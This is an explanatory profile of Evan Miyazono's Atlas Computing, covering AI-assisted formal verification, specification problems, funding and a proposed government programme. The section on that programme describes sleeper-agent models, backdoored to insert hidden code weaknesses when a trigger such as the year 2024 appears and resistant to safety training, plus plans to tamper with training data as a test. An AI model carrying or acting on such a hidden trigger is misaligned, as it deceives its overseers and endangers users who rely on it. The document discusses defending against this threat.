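The summit took its name from guaranteed-safe AI, the wider research programme to develop AI systems with quantified or proved safety properties. It brought together people from research, industry and philanthropy. Miyazono reported "a few small wins" and hoped that a large collaboration would follow. The two government goals depended on other people's decisions, but he had reason to be optimistic. By February 2024, he had found people at several US agencies, including DARPA and the National Security Agency, who supported using AI to scale up formal verification. Judging by his letters, however, Atlas missed all four goals. Its main results were a report, a grant and two departures that led to companies.

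### Progress on proofs and on specifications

In a February 2025 talk, *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono argued that AI could soon make up for the shortage of people qualified to do formal verification. Results since then have moved in the direction he predicted. Later that year, *A benchmark for vericoding* tested off-the-shelf models on more than 12,000 specifications, asking for code and a proof that the code was correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Since then, developers at the Lean FRO, the organization behind Lean, have used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original data.

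In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, but in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026), Tan still described it as challenging for language models.

Formal verification has moved faster in mathematics than in software. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* discusses a 2026 release of AI results with proofs checked by Lean. Readers can check whether the formal version matches the mathematics by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The release also lists the axioms behind each result, which would expose assumed steps like those in Atlas's sorting program.

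This is Miyazono's scheme at its best, but mathematics suits it unusually well because mathematicians generally agree on what a theorem says before anyone proves it. In software, deciding what the program should do is often the hard part, and the vericoding benchmark did not test this because it gave the models their specifications.

When researchers at Loyola University Chicago asked 30 models to write the specifications, the results were much worse. According to AI4FM's *AI for Formal Methods*, the models worked from plain-language descriptions and wrote in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave. At best, 26.6% of the specifications were grammatically valid and 8.6% had the right meaning. Methods that split a description into individual requirements and test each one do far better on specifications in Lean. The organizers of *Specification Engineering*, a 2025 research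 seminar, still included how to validate and repair specifications among the field's basic questions.

Atlas therefore chose a problem that matters more now that proofs are easier to produce, though it did not get far in solving it. It also hoped to draw research away from general-purpose AI, with less success. Atlas had called for new architectures instead of more capable language models, but AI companies kept developing general-purpose models, which got better at writing proofs and produced both the vericoding results and the new zlib.

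ARIA has meanwhile moved closer to Atlas's original plan. The revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* calls for open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. In 2026 the programme offered £20 million for using AI and formal methods to secure critical software. In her letter inviting applications, Ammann wrote that getting the specification right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

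## The change of strategy in 2025 and his present roles

In August 2025, Miyazono told Atlas Computing's supporters that he had become a research fellow at Convergent Research and that Atlas had a new strategy. He would continue much of his work on formal verification and AI hardware at Convergent. Atlas would look for important problems that powerful AI creates and that nobody is solving, and would make it easier for specialists to work on them.

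Miyazono made the change because, he wrote, both technical efforts made more sense at the size of an FRO. In a podcast interview released in May 2026, The Blockchain Socialist's *The Intelligence Curse w/ Evan Miyazono*, he put the cost of an FRO at $10 million to $50 million over three to five years, far more than Atlas had ever raised. Some months before the change, in April 2025, he had reported an appetite for large, well-funded programmes in both areas, and Atlas was already drafting proposals that other people might carry out.

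A hardware proposal he described in the interview shows why a small nonprofit would struggle. Each AI chip would carry a tamper-resistant module with its own cryptographic keys and formally verified software. The module would run an approved monitor on everything the AI produced, report on any training run that used the chip, and check in regularly with a blockchain that national governments controlled jointly. If any of this stopped, the chip would switch off, and if someone forced the module open, the chip would shatter. Chip designers, cryptographers and verification experts would all be needed to build it, and governments would have to reach an agreement before it could be used, which Miyazono doubted would happen.

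### Finding an owner for a problem

Atlas calls its new method "problem-first". Atlas Computing's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* describes roughly these steps:

1. Ask experts what societies will have to solve if AI keeps getting more capable, and pick out the problems that nobody owns.
2. Find the people each problem affects and the funders who might care about it.
3. Sketch a solution, with milestones and a list of the skills a prototype would need.
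4. Recruit an expert to lead the work.
5. Hand the problem over once that person has the resources to work on it full-time.

One of Miyazono's examples is hot patching, or repairing software while it runs. AI shortens the time an attacker needs to exploit a newly discovered flaw, but many systems have to restart before a repair takes effect, and their operators put off restarting them. If Atlas took this on, it might first ask hospitals and power companies what stops them from patching immediately. It would then look for a funder, work out what a prototype had to do, and approach an engineer who had built something similar. The engineer would start with a plan, some interested users and perhaps a first grant.

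To explain this approach, Miyazono wrote in February 2026 that many grantmakers regret the lack of organizations with the context, skills and contacts to solve the most important problems. Atlas adds that a new organization needs many skills only once. For example, a biosecurity expert may never again have to find a first funder or draft a founding plan, so it makes sense for someone else to do these things for each new team.

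Miyazono places Atlas between a think tank and an incubator. A think tank may understand a problem well and propose a good solution, but Atlas treats a report as a means and stays responsible until someone takes over. An incubator assumes that a founder has arrived with the right solution, whereas Atlas starts without a founder and refers people with their own ideas to other institutions.

To do more of this, he wanted to hire "field strategists". They would need to know a field well enough to say confidently that nobody was working on a problem, because they had asked the few people who would know. They would also need to persuade a director at a large company to spend time on an untested solution. In November 2025, Miyazono hoped that a small group would start in December or January. By February he hoped they would start later that quarter, and in the May interview he was still inviting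 candidates.

Work on the lists of problems went faster. Atlas had a public list of possible new organizations by November. By February it had a broader list, which included biosecurity and protecting AI models from theft, and a separate list of about 20 cybersecurity challenges. Miyazono limits the scope to catastrophic harm. If AI makes an existing problem only slightly worse, he leaves it to others unless a funder provides both the money and a suitable person.

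A list of problems is useful only if people take them on. Miyazono counts about seven founders whom he introduced to a problem, a possible solution and their first funder, but that total includes his years at Network Goods as well as Atlas. The two companies that grew out of Atlas, Theorem and Earendil, both began before the new strategy. The new method looks like a deliberate version of how they started, when a specialist came to Atlas for a short project and left to pursue it full-time. In his letters of November 2025 and February 2026 and in the May interview, Miyazono named no problem that someone had taken on since the change. The nearest candidate is a planned FRO for specifications, which he is designing himself.

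Any future success will also raise the question of whether someone else would have taken on the problem anyway. Investors now fund formal verification, for example. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) reported that the London start-up Sequent had raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. The case for Atlas is stronger when it works on problems that offer investors no return.

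### Staff, meetings and money

Atlas gained its own US charity status in 2025, and Tzu Kit Chan joined as chief of staff. Miyazono credited Chan with helping to form the new strategy and taking over urgent but less important tasks, which helped Miyazono get more done and keep to his priorities.

Alexandre Rademaker, who had joined part-time for the specification editor, stayed on as a researcher in formal methods. He is also technical lead of CSLib, a project to express all the concepts of an undergraduate computer science course in Lean. Such a library could help with the problem Atlas met in its sorting exercise, where the definition of "the same items" was empty. Authors who reuse definitions that many people have examined have fewer chances to leave gaps. By February 2026, Rademaker had launched CSLib's website and a project to formalize a library from Amazon's cloud division. The Amazon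 library does arithmetic on very large whole numbers, which much of cryptography depends on.

Atlas also organizes FMxAI, a meeting for people who work on formal methods and machine learning. It had planned a small event alongside a software engineering conference in 2025, but postponed it to hold a larger one in the San Francisco Bay Area in early October. Miyazono reported afterwards that 70% of survey respondents would come again and highly recommend it to colleagues. He did not say in the letter how many people had responded or whether the event had led to any joint work. Atlas's accounts include a project for reimbursing the costs of a second FMxAI event in June 2026.

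Those accounts are public. Atlas's ledger on Open Collective, a site where groups publish their finances, gave these totals in April 2026:

| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Raised | 2,070,077 |
| Spent | 1,902,970 |
| Left | 167,107 |

The earliest large donations date from April 2024, so Atlas had spent just under $80,000 a month on average. At that rate, the balance would last about two months. But an independent charity can hold money elsewhere, so the ledger may not show all of Atlas's funds. Some of the recorded spending may also be transfers.

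The largest sum, $805,000, came through a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors recommend gifts, so the ledger does not identify the original donor. Schmidt Sciences gave $300,000 and Protocol Labs gave $250,000. Amazon has given $75,000 since February 2026, when Miyazono announced the work on its library, though the ledger does not link the two. Earendil has paid in $13,450.

In the May interview, Miyazono said that a shortage of funding was holding Atlas back somewhat. This seems to conflict with his argument that funders lack organizations to support. Perhaps funders want teams that will solve a particular problem and are less willing to pay for the search that comes before such a team exists. If so, Atlas faces the problem he worked on at Network Goods, that people who do valuable early work capture little of its value.

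### A government programme against hidden triggers

On 11 August 2025, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published a plan that Miyazono had submitted to a US Senate call for proposals. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes that the government spend $250 million on a pilot programme to counter sleeper agents, which are AI models sabotaged to behave normally until they meet a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase. An army might rely on a model that becomes unreliable whenever someone mentions a certain city, and nobody would notice until that city became important to its operations.

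His main evidence is a 2024 experiment led by Evan Hubinger. The researchers trained a model to put hidden weaknesses into the code it wrote, but only when a condition was met, such as the year being 2024. The standard methods for making models safe did not remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a trigger is hard to remove once it is there, but not how easily an outsider could plant one, because the researchers controlled the training. Miyazono points out that Russian websites already publish propaganda meant to influence the data that AI companies collect, but biasing a model's answers is much cruder than planting a secret trigger.

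He argues that no existing group has both the motive and the means to deal with this. AI companies are racing each other and have too few security experts to develop the tools separately. Nonprofits are too small. He thinks a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI works on exactly the right problem, but on too small a scale and without close ties to the companies.

The plan would therefore create an AI Security Office under the Departments of Defense and Commerce, with fewer than 200 staff. Attacking teams from a few respected security firms would try to break into the companies' systems and tamper with training data in harmless but detectable ways. Defending teams would advise the companies on security and try to stop the attacks. The plan is modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, a military exercise that exposed weaknesses in US networks and led to the forerunner of US Cyber Command.

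The timetable for the pilot is short:

- **Day 30:** the two departments have provided the money, and the director and deputies are in post.
- **Day 60:** the office signs contracts worth $185 million. Fourteen, at $10 million each, go to attacking and defending teams, and three, at $15 million each, pay for secure computing.
- **Day 150:** the attackers carry out an exercise scheduled in advance.
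- **Day 180:** they demonstrate tampering on released models, and the office publishes summaries of what it has learned.

Two departments would have to agree on money and leadership within a month, which is optimistic. The pilot would do more to measure the threat than to remove it. Finding triggers inside a finished model, the hardest part of the problem, is only a possible goal of a later three-year programme, which could cost billions of dollars. Other possible goals include proving security properties of the companies' software and checking that hardware runs only the intended work, the two subjects Miyazono had just taken to Convergent.

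In his August letter, he wrote that China hawks and advocates of AI security might agree on this proposal more than on anything else he had come across. The plan gives hawks a defence against a foreign rival, with the Department of Defense in a leading role and no new regulation to slow American companies. People worried about AI itself get research on whether a model that behaves well under examination will keep doing so, and it matters little to them whether a foreign agent planted the bad behaviour or it arose by accident. The alliance might break down if one side disliked a result, for instance if the attackers found that a leading model was too easy to corrupt to put into service. The Institute for Progress presents the plan as one of a series of projects that "need people to build them", which is the problem Atlas now exists to solve.

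### Proofs and ordinary security

Atlas's example of a neglected problem comes from cybersecurity, where attackers could also use an AI system that finds flaws for another to repair. Atlas still prefers proof, which it says could let a developer show that an updated program has "no bugs", even without a list of the bugs in the old version.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* explains that verification often means proving the absence of certain kinds of bug, such as errors in how a program handles memory, so "no bugs" is too strong. Even then, the specification can be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes such a case in a library for ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. It reports that the formal specification had contained an error since its first version in August 2024. A proof that the code matched the specification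 should have exposed the mismatch, but the developers had told the checker to assume that step, while their status page listed the component as verified.

A hospital that leaves old software unpatched or lets staff reuse passwords will gain little from a proof about one of its programs. But Miyazono is mainly concerned with flaws that have no patch yet because few people know of them, so prompt patching cannot protect against them. In the interview, he cited a recent talk by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had AI-discovered flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that still had to be checked.

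Some of his other suggestions deal with ordinary security and do not require a complete specification of what a program should do. He suggests hot patching, which would make it easier to keep software up to date. He wants funders to keep security firms on retainer to check the flaws that AI finds, so that repairs do not have to wait for a few busy researchers. He also proposes that servers carry a digital signature that lets an AI system confirm it is testing its user's own machine and not attacking someone else's.

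### The planned FRO and his current titles

The specification work now depends on the FRO that Miyazono is designing with Convergent. The FRO would build tools to validate specifications. He would like them to work for mathematical theorems, software and hardware, and eventually for contracts and parts of the tax code.

His most ambitious use for them is a kind of bill of rights for AI. Before acting, a system would have to prove that, as far as it could tell, the action followed a set of basic rules. He prefers this to training a system to be virtuous, because societies govern people by ground rules and do not ask everyone to imitate the most moral person. But he conceded that specifying something like honesty looks "completely intractable today". Tax rules and building codes are a more realistic start, since they are at least written down already.

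Convergent already runs one FRO in this area. According to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*, it began in July 2023 with a five-year mission to make Lean easier to use and able to handle much larger proofs. Miyazono's FRO would work on the earlier step of deciding what to prove.

It does not seem to have launched. He was still raising money for it at the time of the interview released in May 2026. ARIA (2026) reported on 30 April that Convergent had launched ten FROs in the United States and, that month, its first two in Britain, Meridial and Echo Labs. Neither British FRO works on specifications.

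Miyazono held posts at both Atlas and Convergent in mid-2026. In June, the Foresight Institute listed him as co-founder and chief executive of Atlas. In July, Convergent's staff page listed him as a research fellow working on bottlenecks in AI security.
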